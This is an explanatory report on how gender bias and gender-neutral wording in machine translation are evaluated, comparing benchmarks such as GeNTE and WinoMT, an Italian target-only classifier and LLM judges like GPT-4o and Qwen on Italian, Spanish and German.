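### What the editing removes

A single label per sentence works only if everyone mentioned in the sentence needs the same kind of wording, which is often not the case. For example, a Spanish translation of "My sister thanked the citizens" that follows the neutral norm would keep *mi hermana* and use a neutral term such as *la ciudadanía* for the citizens. A version with *los ciudadanos* instead would contain unwarranted gender marking, if masculine generics count as gendered. But both versions contain *hermana*, so a classifier calls both "gendered", and both would pass if the sentence were labelled "cued".

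GeNTE edited 203 entries that mentioned people who needed different kinds of form, so that everyone in a sentence needed the same kind. This makes the scoring sound, but a good result doesn't show that a system can treat two people in one sentence differently.

The cued sentences in Europarl are mostly about men, so a second set of edits balanced the genders. The researchers copied entries and swapped the gendered words in the copies, which added 373 entries (247 feminine and 126 masculine), about half of GeNTE's cued sentences. For the other languages, Savoldi and colleagues made 621 edits for Spanish, 652 for German and 702 for Greek, about 60% of them to balance the genders.

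The balance is useful because a system that always chose the masculine would score misleadingly well on the original sentences. But the edited set no longer shows how often that system would misgender someone in actual parliamentary debates.

The even split between ambiguous and cued sources is artificial as well, since ambiguous sentences were much easier to find in Europarl. An overall score depends heavily on this mix. If a is a system's accuracy on ambiguous sources, c its accuracy on cued ones and p the share of ambiguous sources, then

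overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Suppose a system is right on 30% of ambiguous sources and 95% of cued ones. It scores 62.5% on an even split, 43% if four fifths of the sources are ambiguous, and 82% if one fifth are. Anyone who knows both accuracies can calculate the score for another mix, as long as the sentences within each group are similar to those in the test, but the overall score alone isn't enough.

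### Ambiguous sources only

Some researchers do without individual labels by removing gender cues from every source. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated WinoMT into Basque, which has no grammatical gender and does not distinguish "he" from "she". English sentences that differed only in the pronoun became identical in Basque. Removing the duplicates left 1,827 sentences, a set they call WinoMTeus.

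They had 15 systems translate these into Spanish, and 14 of those systems also translate them into French. A language model extracted the occupations with their articles, and its extractions were correct in 95.5% of a manually checked sample. The researchers then inferred the gender from the article or the occupation's ending. Every system favoured masculine forms.

They then compared how often each occupation was translated as feminine with the share of women in that occupation in Basque labour statistics. For Spanish, the correlation was highest for GPT-5 (0.49) and lowest for Llama 3.1 8B (0.07). In the statistics, 96.5% of housekeepers are women, but across the systems the masculine form appeared in Spanish about 24 times as often as that share would predict.

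However, labour statistics cannot serve as a gold label, because they describe a workforce, and the housekeeper in a particular sentence may be of any gender. A system that matched the statistics perfectly would translate nearly every housekeeper as a woman, which is the stereotyping that advocates of neutral translation want to avoid.

A correlation also ignores how often the system uses feminine forms overall. If a system used them exactly half as often as the statistics suggest for every occupation, the correlation would be 1 despite the strong masculine bias. Murillo and colleagues therefore separately report how far each occupation departs from its expected share.

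Prior Bias, the share of masculine forms when the English has "they" instead of "he" or "she", uses no outside standard. Manna and colleagues say that without a cue there is "no notion of correctness", so they report a preference rather than an error rate. Advocates of neutral translation would disagree, because they consider a neutral form correct. Prior Bias gives no credit for neutral forms because it excludes outputs with no detected gender, which the accuracy score counts as errors.

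The measure is most useful alongside scores on cued sentences. TowerInstruct used the right gender for 52.0% of the women in WinoMT, up from 23.3% for Llama 2. For men, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. Its masculine default was also weaker, but it must have made better use of the pronouns too, because the share of sentence pairs with both genders right nearly tripled, to 36.7%. Using more feminine forms everywhere would not explain that increase.

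### Pairs in which only one source states the gender

Neither of these designs shows whether a system becomes more neutral when the gender is unknown. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) tested this with pairs of short dialogues. A character says "I think I'm awkward", and the narrator adds "she said" in one version and "they said" in the other. Everything else stays the same. Other pairs conceal the gender by using only "I" or "you".

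The program looks up the translated adjective in a dictionary that gives its gender. In Spanish, *altanera* ("haughty") is feminine, while *arrogante* has the same form in the masculine and feminine. The neutral response is the share of neutral translations when the gender is unknown minus the share when it is known.

The subtraction matters because some adjectives are neutral by chance. On average, 39% of the Spanish translations were neutral even when the source stated the gender. A count of neutral outputs would credit the systems for such translations, although their neutrality has nothing to do with ambiguity.

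The researchers examined 21 systems from a 2024 competition, translating into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. When the source had only "I" or "you", no system's neutral share changed by more than three percentage points. GPT-4's Spanish output is typical of the strongest masculine defaults:

| Source | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Leaves it open with "I" or "you" | 56% | 6% | 37% |

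GPT-4's output clearly depended on the missing cue, but the change was from feminine to masculine forms.

With "they", two systems became more neutral in Icelandic and three in Czech, but none did in Spanish. The largest increase was in Claude 3.5's Icelandic translations, from 22% to 40%, mainly because it used bracketed endings that give both the masculine and feminine forms. Dawkins and colleagues count these as a neutral strategy, though they acknowledge that the endings are not fully neutral.

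A response of zero is hard to interpret alone, because a system would get it by always using neutral adjectives or by never using them. Evaluators therefore also have to report the neutral share for sources with a known gender. The test is easier than GeNTE by design. Most of the adjectives have neutral synonyms, and each requires only one decision, whereas a Europarl sentence in GeNTE may need several words changed.

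### What gold labels buy and what they cost

When a benchmark provides a gold gender label for every source sentence, an evaluator can judge each translation by reading only the target. The developer can then count the errors, whereas the totals alone would give only a range. These judgments are exact in principle, but in practice they are only as accurate as the program that reads the target.

Scoring also takes little work once the labels exist. Evaluators used the same WinoMT annotations for six systems and eight target languages in 2019, and have used them for many models since. The labels can be reused because they belong to the English sentences rather than to any one translation.

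A test set doesn't transfer automatically to a new target language. Translating "child" requires a choice of gender in Italian but not in German, where *das Kind* is neuter whatever the child's gender. Savoldi and colleagues had to replace sentences that no longer required such a choice in the new language.

References cost more than labels. The three translators who wrote GeNTE's neutral Italian versions were each paid €60 an hour for 14 hours, or €2,520 in total, and the other languages needed new translators. That is a small sum for a research project, but the 1,500 sentences all come from one parliament, so results on them may not carry over to medical letters or film subtitles. Developers can also tune a system to a fixed test, and Stanovsky and colleagues warned that WinoMT would probably be easy to overfit.

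The labels don't help with any other text. If a hospital translates a new letter into Spanish and the classifier returns "gendered", there is no annotation to compare that result with. The English letter may have used "she" or left the patient's gender unspecified, and a person or a program has to read it to find out.

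## How do classifiers that read only the translation work?

Even when every source sentence has a gold label, a program still has to classify the translation as gendered or neutral. In *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, the GeNTE researchers first tried standard metrics that compare a translation with a reference. These proved unreliable, so the researchers built a classifier.

### Why comparison with a reference fails

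The test used the 200 GeNTE sentences that three translators had neutralised independently. Half were ambiguous about gender and half contained gender cues. Amazon Translate and DeepL used gendered wording for almost all the ambiguous sentences, so the researchers edited neutral wording into those translations, changing about 12% of the words. They scored every translation against both gendered and neutral references. A usable metric should give a neutral translation a higher score against a neutral reference than against a gendered one.

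In *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, Piergentili (2026) recalculated the results without comparing any edited translation to the reference its neutral wording came from. The table shows the scores for DeepL's neutral translations.

| Metric | Against neutral references | Against gendered references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 24.91 | 22.82 |
| METEOR | 48.34 | 47.37 |
| chrF | 55.49 | 55.81 |
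| BERTScore | 84.25 | 84.36 |
| COMET | 84.89 | 85.06 |
| BLEURT | 76.30 | 76.79 |

The last four metrics gave better scores with the wrong reference. A seventh metric, TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference, gave better scores with the right one. With gendered translations, all seven metrics gave better scores with the right reference.

BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics, which compare meanings more than exact words. *La cittadinanza* ("the citizenry") and *i cittadini* ("the citizens", masculine) mean almost the same thing, so a metric designed to overlook differences in wording is unlikely to score them very differently. Piergentili suggests that neutral expressions are also rarer in the text these metrics were trained on.

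BLEU, METEOR and TER match words. They got the totals right but were unreliable on single sentences. TER correctly identified 65.8% of DeepL's neutral translations, BLEU was close to chance, and METEOR was below chance at 42.7%.

The problem is that a sentence has many valid neutral versions. For "along with all my colleagues", the gendered reference has *Insieme a tutti i miei colleghi*, and the three translators wrote:

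- *Insieme agli altri membri* ("with the other members")
- *Insieme a ogni collega* ("with each colleague")
- *Insieme a tutte le persone con cui lavoro* ("with all the people I work with")

Suppose a system produces the last version and the reference is the first. The two share only the word *insieme*, but the system's version shares *insieme a* with the gendered reference, so a metric that counts matching words would tend to label it "gendered".

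This is typical of the whole set. The translators' neutral versions of ambiguous sentences had BLEU scores of 76 to 77 when compared with each other, and 73 to 76 when compared with the gendered original. So two good neutral translations are hardly more alike than a neutral and a gendered one.

### Training on synthetic sentences

The classifier doesn't need a reference translation. It builds on UmBERTo, a language model trained on Italian web text. UmBERTo converts a sentence into lists of numbers, one of which represents the whole sentence. The researchers added a layer that uses this list to label the sentence "gendered" or "neutral", and trained the combined model on labelled examples.

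No large collection of gender-neutral Italian existed, so they had GPT-3.5 write one:

1. The researchers compiled about 200 sets of neutral, masculine and feminine expressions, such as *il vicinato*, *i vicini* and *le vicine* for "the neighbours". Varying the articles and switching between singular and plural gave them 800 sets.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote about 60,000 sentences in groups of three that differed only in this expression. Most had the same simple structure, with the subject first.
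3. GPT-3.5 rewrote the groups with more context and variety, which added about 320,000 sentences.

The second round produced more varied sentences but also more errors. In samples of 100 sentences, about 10% were faulty after the first round and about 40% after the second, where many had the wrong gender form. The researchers kept the second batch, hoping that the variety would help the classifier generalise. Piergentili later put the size of the finished set at about 240,000, although the two rounds add up to 380,000.

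A third of the sentences were masculine, a third feminine and a third neutral. The researchers grouped the masculine and feminine sentences as "gendered" because they only wanted to know whether a sentence marked gender at all.

On the test described above, the classifier was right for 89.8% of DeepL's translations and 87.2% of Amazon's. TER, the best of the metrics, was right for about 78%. The classifier was about equally good on gendered and neutral text.

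Every cued source in this test had a gendered translation, and every ambiguous source had a neutral one. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test incorrect translations. A classifier might also have relied on other differences between the two groups, such as the names and titles common in cued sentences.

### The GPT-4 study

In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could translate GeNTE's 750 ambiguous sentences into gender-neutral Italian. They also tested Amazon Translate and DeepL, and ran GPT-4 both without special instructions and with six prompts, each containing three worked examples. Some prompts only showed a gendered and a neutral translation side by side, while others explained step by step which expressions to replace.

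Three native Italian speakers, each an author of the paper, judged translations of the same 200 sentences from each of the nine set-ups, 1,800 in total. They labelled each one neutral, partially neutral or gendered, and rated how acceptable the neutral wording was. Without instructions, only about 3% of the translations were even partially neutral. With the prompts, GPT-4 produced 65% to 70% fully neutral translations and about 15% partially neutral ones.

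The annotators agreed almost perfectly on neutrality, with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. They agreed much less on acceptability. For example, one translation turned "journalists" into *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo* ("people working in journalism"). Two annotators mainly found the wording awkward, but the third rejected it, partly because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist.

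Savoldi and colleagues relied on people because the classifier gives one label for the whole sentence and ignores its meaning. If a system translated "I am happy" as *Sono triste* ("I am sad"), the classifier would still count the translation as a success, because *triste* has the same form for men and women.

A target-only classifier could still give valid results for gender alone in this study. Every source sentence was ambiguous, so any gendered translation contained unwarranted marking. The classifier's accuracy depended only on how well it detected gender marking in the Italian text.

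### Precision, recall and F1

Piergentili and colleagues later ran the classifier on 1,080 of the study's GPT-4 translations, counting partially neutral ones as gendered. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: gendered |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: neutral | 696 | 44 |
| Humans: gendered | 181 | 159 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "neutral" verdicts that are right, here 696 out of 877, or 79.36%. Recall is the share of the truly neutral translations that it finds, 696 out of 740, or 94.05%. A classifier could get perfect recall by calling everything neutral, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

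F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. Here it is 86.09%.

The F1 score for the neutral class makes the classifier look better than it is, because most of these translations are neutral and a program that always answered "neutral" would score 81.3%. The score also doesn't count the 159 gendered translations that the classifier identified correctly. If "gendered" is the class of interest, recall is only 46.8% and F1 is 58.6%.

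The second set of figures matters more to a developer who wants to know how often GPT-4 added gender. The classifier labelled 203 translations as gendered, which suggests a rate of 18.8%, while the human labels give 31.5%.

Partially neutral translations may explain many of the misses. The training sentences differ in a single expression, whereas a partially neutral translation neutralises one expression and leaves another gendered.

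The classifier also overcounted neutral text in ordinary machine translation. Savoldi and colleagues compared an updated version of the classifier with their own annotations. Their scores imply that people found 3 of Amazon Translate's 200 translations fully neutral, while the classifier found 48. For DeepL, the implied counts were 3 by people and 43 by the classifier.

The classifier was much better at ranking the nine set-ups by how much neutral text they produced. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.91. But half of the 36 pairs compare a prompted GPT-4 with a system that had no instructions, and these differ so much that even a poor classifier would rank them correctly.

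### The 2025 baseline

Piergentili and colleagues also used the classifier as the Italian baseline when they tested LLM judges in 2025. This time they ran it on both human references for nearly all of GeNTE's sentences, including gendered references for ambiguous sources and neutral references for cued ones. The table shows how often it recognised each kind of reference.

| Source | Gendered reference | Neutral reference |
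|---|---|---|
| Cued | 92.76% | 66.49% |
| Ambiguous | 76.81% | 89.41% |

The classifier was right in 81.37% of cases overall. The earlier test had covered only two of these combinations, gendered wording for cued sources and neutral wording for ambiguous ones. The classifier does well on those two, averaging 91.1% accuracy, but averages only 71.7% on the other two.

A target-only classifier takes only the translation as input, so the difference must come from the Italian sentences. Many gendered references for ambiguous sources use masculine generics such as *i cittadini*, which may be harder to recognise as gendered than a title such as *signora*. Neutral references for cued sources often keep a person's name, and the classifier may have learned to associate names with gendered wording.

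Whatever their cause, these errors inflate the translation system's score. If the system uses the masculine for an ambiguous source and the classifier misreads the translation as neutral, the classifier's label matches the gold label and the translation counts as correct. The same happens when the system needlessly neutralises a source that contains a gender cue and the classifier labels the translation as gendered.

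If the classifier read system output as accurately as it read the references, a system that always chose the right gender on an evenly split test would score about 91% instead of 100%, and one that always chose the wrong gender would score about 28% instead of 0%. The classifier would rank the two systems correctly, but the gap between them would be about 63 points instead of 100.

### Rewriting within one language

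The classifier also needs no gold labels to judge rewrites of gendered Italian into neutral Italian, such as *il 79% delle persone laureate* ("79% of graduates", literally "of graduated people") for the masculine *il 79% dei laureati*. *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) includes this rewriting task in a challenge for language models, along with finding gendered expressions in Italian text and translating fairly from English.

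For neutral rewriting, the models receive administrative texts from the University of Brescia and GeNTE's gendered references for ambiguous sources. The classifier labels each rewrite, and the score is the percentage labeled neutral. For the GeNTE translation task, Frenda and colleagues instead compare the classifier's output with the gold label for each sentence.

GFG belongs to CALAMITA, a community project that tests language models in Italian. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that smaller models had more trouble with neutral rewriting. Minerva-7B mostly kept the masculine forms, even though its developers trained it from scratch on Italian.

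A neutral label doesn't show that a rewrite is good, because a model could get one by deleting the graduates from the sentence. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, therefore score both whether a rewrite is neutral and how well it preserves the original meaning. Scoring meaning preservation requires the original text, even though both texts are in the same language.

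### What limits the classifier

For translations from mixed sources, the classifier depends on gold labels. Even with them, it can't detect misgendering, because it puts masculine and feminine in one class. This was a design choice, since the training sentences already come in masculine, feminine and neutral versions and could train a classifier with three labels. Comparing that classifier's output with the gold labels could reveal a masculine translation where the gold label is "feminine".

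Long translations can also be a problem. The example code in FBK-MT's *GeNTE Evaluator*, the classifier's public release, reads only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words), so a gendered word after that point would not affect the label.

Finally, the classifier works only for Italian. A Spanish or German version would need a suitable base model, new sets of neutral, masculine and feminine expressions, and new training sentences. Generating the Italian sentences with GPT-3.5 cost only about $13, so the main expense would probably be paying people who know the language well enough to write the expressions and check the results. An LLM judge avoids this expense, and its prompt can include the English sentence.

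## How accurately does a judge that reads both sentences decide?

An LLM judge can check a translation against the gender cues in the English, so it doesn't need a gold label. In the most detailed test of such judges, Piergentili and colleagues (2025) ran five models on Italian, Spanish and German. GPT-4o, the best of the five, usually identified whether a translation marked gender, but it was less reliable at judging whether the English justified the marking. In Italian and Spanish, it accepted as correct more than a third of the translations with unjustified gender marking.

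### Five models and four prompts

The researchers used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. The other four models are open: Qwen 2.5 in two sizes (32 and 72 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek adapted using its reasoning model R1. Before the experiment, all five translated English into the three languages about as well as Tower 13B, a model built for translation. If one of them judges poorly, weak Spanish or German is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

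The four prompts differ in what the judge receives and in whether it must annotate individual phrases before it labels the sentence.

| The judge receives | Label only | Phrase annotation, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | "Gendered" or "neutral" | The gender of each phrase about people, then the same label |
| Source and target | "Neutral", "correctly gendered" or "wrongly gendered" | The gender of each phrase and whether it is correct, then the same label |

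The annotation step imitates chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The instructions are in English for all three languages. They tell the judge to find every phrase that refers to people and to ignore gender that is only grammatical, so *los ciudadanos* is masculine but *la ciudadanía*, though grammatically feminine, is neutral. When the judge has the source, a masculine phrase is correct only if the English contains a masculine cue such as "he" or "Mr", and a feminine phrase only if it contains a feminine cue. Names don't count as cues, so the judge should label *profesora* as wrong if the English is "Maria is a teacher".

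The instructions don't cover a translation that gets one person's gender right and another's wrong. If "My sister thanked the citizens" is translated with *mi hermana* and *los ciudadanos*, for example, both gendered labels would fit. This rarely matters in mGeNTE, whose makers edited such sentences, but it would matter in ordinary text.

Each prompt also contains eight worked examples from mGeNTE, balanced between cued and ambiguous sources, gendered and neutral references, and masculine and feminine gender. The researchers left these entries out of the test. They also restricted the models' output to a fixed format, so every answer contained a usable label.

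The judges assessed mGeNTE's human references, not machine translations. The published percentages imply that 746 ambiguous and 746 cued sources per language remained in the test. A gendered reference should be labelled "correctly gendered" if the source is cued and "wrongly gendered" if it is ambiguous. A neutral reference should always be labelled "neutral". The study doesn't cover Greek, which Savoldi and colleagues added to mGeNTE later.

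### The "ciudadanos" example

One ambiguous source demands transparency so that "the citizens" don't feel swindled or sacrificed to economic interests. The gendered Spanish reference contains the words *los ciudadanos no se sientan estafados o víctimas sacrificadas*. GPT-4o gave these answers:

- **Target only, label only:** "gendered".
- **Target only, with annotation:** *los ciudadanos* and *se sientan estafados* are masculine, *víctimas sacrificadas* is neutral, and the sentence is "gendered".
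- **Source and target, label only:** "wrongly gendered".
- **Source and target, with annotation:** the two masculine phrases are wrong, the neutral one is correct, and the sentence is "wrongly gendered".

All four answers are right. The annotations even mark the grammatically feminine *víctimas sacrificadas* as neutral. With the source, an editor can also use them to see which words to change.

### From detecting gender to judging it

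Piergentili and colleagues scored the source-aware prompts in two ways. One score merges "correctly gendered" and "wrongly gendered" into a single label, so it measures only whether the judge distinguished gendered from neutral wording. The other score requires the exact label. The table shows both scores for GPT-4o with the source, the target and phrase annotation.

| | Italian | German | Spanish |
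|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered labels merged | 90.72% | 91.76% | 95.08% |
| All three labels | 77.38% | 84.22% | 80.73% |

The paper's main text gives the 95.08% as a German result, but its detailed tables list it under Spanish. On the merged score, only GPT-4o beat the Italian classifier (81.37%).

GPT-4o scored 13 points lower in Italian, 8 in German and 14 in Spanish when it had to say whether the gender was right. Piergentili and colleagues suggest that a third label makes the task harder and that LLMs have trouble using information from another language. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that LLM judges generally do better with a reference translation than with the source sentence.

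Even the three-label score overstates how well GPT-4o used the source. Half of the test sentences are neutral references, whose right label is "neutral" regardless of the English. A judge would score 68.2% in Italian, 69.6% in German and 71.2% in Spanish without reading the English if it recognised gendered and neutral wording as well as GPT-4o and called every gendered translation correct.

GPT-4o scored about 9, 15 and 10 points more than that. If it had also made the right decision about every translation it recognised as gendered, the gain would have been 22 to 24 points. By this measure, it achieved about two thirds of the possible gain in German and two fifths in the other two languages.

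In his doctoral thesis, Piergentili (2026) acknowledges that the three labels are not equally common and that separate figures for each would have been more informative. He kept overall accuracy as the measure so that the results could be compared with those of his other experiments.

### What phrase annotation adds

Asking the models to annotate phrases first improved every model's three-label score in every language. The table omits Mistral Small because some of its published Spanish figures are identical to its German ones, which looks like a copying error.

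| Model | Italian | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.64% → 77.38% | 71.25% → 84.22% | 67.16% → 80.73% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 29.49% → 75.24% | 48.42% → 82.48% | 46.88% → 77.68% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.86% → 66.55% | 52.38% → 73.93% | 61.43% → 73.26% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 28.22% → 60.59% | 37.00% → 65.13% | 37.13% → 68.84% |

Without annotation, the open models tended to label everything as gendered. Qwen 72B recognised only 39.54% of the neutral German references this way, but 87.47% when it had to annotate the phrases. GPT-4o was more accurate without annotation than the open models, and in German and Spanish it improved on both gendered and neutral references with annotation.

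The Italian improvements are probably exaggerated, because the scores without annotation are all below the 50% that a judge would get by always answering "neutral". GPT-4o recognised 71.12% of the neutral Italian references when it saw only the target, but 11.19% when the label-only prompt also included the source. It had no similar drop in German or Spanish.

Qwen 72B's results with the same Italian prompt are just as odd. It recognised 11.13% of the neutral references for ambiguous sources, but 85.81% of the neutral translations that GPT-4 had produced from such sources in an earlier study. The paper doesn't explain this, and something may have gone wrong in the Italian runs. GPT-4o's gains of 13 to 14 points in German and Spanish are a more reliable indication of how much annotation helps a strong model.

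GPT-4o also told gendered from neutral wording more accurately when the prompt included the source, although this task doesn't require it. With phrase annotation, its accuracy rose from 84.25% to 90.72% in Italian, from 90.72% to 91.76% in German and from 89.08% to 95.08% in Spanish. The English may have helped it work out which phrases referred to people. But the source-aware prompt also required it to judge whether each phrase was correct, which may have led to a closer analysis. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

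Nobody checked the phrase annotations, because mGeNTE has no gold labels for phrases. A judge can reach the right sentence label for the wrong reason, for example by marking *víctimas* as feminine and overlooking *los ciudadanos*. An editor who uses the annotations to find words to change has no measure of how often the annotations are right.

### Unwarranted forms that pass as correct

The two scoring methods use the same answers, so the difference between their scores shows what GPT-4o did after it had recognised a translation as gendered. Piergentili and colleagues don't report these differences, but the table gives them in the third and sixth rows, next to the published figures.

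| GPT-4o's verdict on gendered references | Italian | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous source: gendered, with either label | 90.21% | 88.47% | 95.58% |
| Ambiguous source: "wrongly gendered" (right) | 51.88% | 81.37% | 58.98% |
| **Ambiguous source: "correctly gendered" (mistake)** | **38.3%** | **7.1%** | **36.6%** |
| Cued source: gendered, with either label | 99.33% | 99.60% | 99.87% |
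| Cued source: "correctly gendered" (right) | 84.32% | 76.54% | 79.09% |
| **Cued source: "wrongly gendered" (mistake)** | **15.0%** | **23.1%** | **20.8%** |

In Italian, for example, GPT-4o recognised gender in 673 of the 746 gendered references for ambiguous sources, labelling 387 of them as wrong and accepting 286. It called the other 73 neutral. Suppose a translation system always marked gender when the English left it open. If GPT-4o judged that system's Italian output as it judged the references, it would report unwarranted marking in about half of the translations instead of all of them.

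One possible explanation is that GPT-4o treats the masculine generic as normal usage. A comparison of its Spanish verdicts with and without phrase annotation is consistent with this. Every reference translation in the next table translates a gender-ambiguous source with gendered wording, so "wrongly gendered" is the only correct verdict.

| GPT-4o's label, Spanish | Without annotation | With annotation |
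|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| Correctly gendered | 3.6% | 36.6% |
| Wrongly gendered | 42.8% | 59.0% |

Without annotation, GPT-4o labelled more than half of these translations neutral. Annotating the phrases led it to classify nearly all the translations as gendered, but it labelled most of the newly detected ones "correctly gendered". If many of these are masculine generics, annotation helped GPT-4o detect them, but it still accepted them as correct. Mendívil Giró would also accept *los ciudadanos*, but the prompt rules this out by listing the phrase as masculine and requiring a masculine cue in the English. Nobody has tested this explanation by sorting the accepted sentences into generics and other forms.

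German also has masculine generics, such as *die Bürger* ("the citizens"), but GPT-4o accepted few unwarranted German forms. It also rejected more correct forms in German than in the other languages, so part of its success in German may come from a greater tendency to answer "wrong". Because of these rejections, a system that translated every cued German source correctly would still appear to get the gender wrong in 23% of them.

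Despite these mistakes, the judge can distinguish the earlier example's systems A (neutral only for ambiguous sources) and B (neutral only for cued ones), which a target-only evaluator scores equally. If GPT-4o read their Italian translations as it read the references, it would call between 7.5% and 12.4% of A's translations wrongly gendered, and between 25.9% and 34.4% of B's. (These are ranges because the tables don't show which gendered label it gave the neutral references it misread.) The true figures are 0% and 50%, so the judge ranks the systems correctly but makes the difference look much smaller than it is.

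### Models with opposite weaknesses

Qwen 2.5 32B was far better than GPT-4o at rejecting unwarranted gender in Italian. It marked 90.32% of the gendered references for ambiguous sources as wrong, compared with 51.88% for GPT-4o. But it recognised only 47.32% of all neutral references, compared with 86.66% for GPT-4o.

If a developer's system translates ambiguous sources, GPT-4o would miss nearly half of the gendered translations but label only about one in ten neutral ones as gendered. Qwen 32B would catch nine in ten of the gendered translations but mislabel four in ten of the neutral ones. Which judge is more useful depends on how often the system marks gender.

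Choosing between "correctly gendered" and "wrongly gendered" is the decision that requires the source sentence. The published figures also let readers calculate how often a judge made this choice correctly, counting only the gendered references it recognised as gendered. A judge that always chose "correctly gendered" would be right 51% to 57% of the time, depending on the model and language.

| Model | Italian | German | Spanish |
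|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 84.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.6% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.8% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 88.6% | 88.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-4o has the best overall score in all three languages but the worst score for checking gender against the English source. It leads overall because it was much better at recognising neutral wording, which doesn't depend on the source. A judge chosen for its overall accuracy would therefore be the worst one for this check.

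Each model's score covers only the references it recognised as gendered, so the comparison is imperfect. Qwen 72B missed about a fifth of the gendered Italian references for ambiguous sources, and those may have been the harder ones. But the two 32-billion-parameter models missed only about 6% of these references and still did much better than GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o to detect gendered wording and a Qwen model to check it against the source might work better than either alone, but the study didn't include this combination.

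### Neutral wording always counts as correct

The prompts define a neutral phrase as correct whatever the English contains, because it only avoids marking gender. The judge therefore doesn't have to make the difficult decision of how much the reader loses, but this rule hides over-neutralisation, in which a system removes gender given in the source.

A perfect judge would never label a system's translations "wrongly gendered" if the system neutralised everything, even if half of the sources contained a cue. The judge would count turning "sister" into "relative" as neutral, just like turning *los ciudadanos* into *la ciudadanía*. A developer who tried only to reduce "wrongly gendered" labels could therefore succeed by removing gender everywhere. Only someone who knew that many of the sources had cues would recognise the absence of "correctly gendered" labels as a warning.

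With these prompts, a judge with both texts can object when neutral wording is missing, but not when it is unnecessary. This only partly supports the claim in Piergentili's thesis that such a judge can also assess whether neutral wording is appropriate. The thesis gives the example "women tend to live longer than men", where a neutral translation would lose the comparison, but the prompt would still require the judge to accept it.

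A fourth label for needlessly neutral translations would be easy to add, since the judge already reads the English. Its accuracy is unknown, because none of the scores above measure how reliably the judge finds gender cues in the English when the translation has no gendered word to compare them with.

### Misgendering and an earlier judge

The only "wrongly gendered" translations in the test are ones that mark a gender the source doesn't specify. In mGeNTE, the gendered reference for a cued source always has the right gender, so no item pairs "she" with a masculine translation. The eight worked examples in the prompts come from the same references, so they don't demonstrate this error either. The results therefore don't measure how often the judges would notice a system calling a woman *el doctor*. A contradiction might be easier to spot than a missing cue, but that remains to be tested.

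An earlier LLM judge did have to assess translations with the wrong gender. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* as an alternative to word matching, which left at least a fifth of the translations in their experiments unscored, for example because a system wrote *maestra* instead of *profesora*. The judge receives the source, the translation, the person to check and the gender the translation should give that person, and answers "accurate" or "inaccurate".

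Lee and colleagues first tried it on human references with the right and the wrong gender. Some came from MuST-SHE and some from GATE, a set of English sentences that mention up to three people of ambiguous gender. The F1 scores for recognising correct translations were as follows:

| Test set | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuST-SHE | 95.6% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| GATE | 95.5% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

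In all six tests, the judge wrongly accepted more translations than it wrongly rejected. The problem was worst for French in GATE, where precision was 81.4%, so nearly one in five "accurate" verdicts was wrong.

They then compared the judge with human annotators on 200 Spanish machine translations. The two agreed on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.691. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because it corrects for agreement expected by chance, which works out to about 77% from these two figures.

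By the judge's scoring, ChatGPT's translations of GATE sentences had the right gender in 94.7% of the cases that word matching could score, but in only 79.9% of the others. ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 90.6% when scored by the judge and 96.6% when scored by word matching.

These results are better than those of Piergentili and colleagues, but the task was easier. Lee and colleagues gave the judge the required gender, which served the same purpose as a gold label. The judge only had to find the person in the translation and identify the gender of the form used, without working out from the English whether that form was justified.

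*FairQE*, by Jang and colleagues, also gives its judge this kind of help. When the source states a gender, the scoring prompt includes a gender error flag with an explanation, and versions of the translation in other genders. The judge then decides how much the error should lower the score.

### Machine output and newer models

Piergentili and colleagues also tested their judges on the 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4 that human experts had labelled. All the source sentences were ambiguous about gender, so the judges only had to recognise gendered wording. GPT-4o's best F1 score for the neutral class was 87.02%, barely above the classifier's 86.09%.

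Despite this score, GPT-4o missed many errors, as the classifier did. People had labelled 340 translations gendered. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o found 179 of them using the target-only prompt with annotation and 165 using the source-aware prompt, and that the classifier found 159. With either prompt, GPT-4o had recognised about 90% of the gendered wording in the human references for ambiguous Italian sources.

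Partially neutral translations may explain much of the difference, because the experts' "gendered" group included them, while the human references are meant to be either gendered or neutral throughout. A single label also can't show whether a translation has one gendered word left or ten, as Piergentili and colleagues acknowledge.

All five judges are out of date, and much more capable models have replaced GPT-4o. Piergentili's March 2026 thesis covers the same five models, and nobody appears to have published results from the three-label test with newer ones. Current models may make far fewer of these mistakes, but the 2025 scores can't show how many they make.

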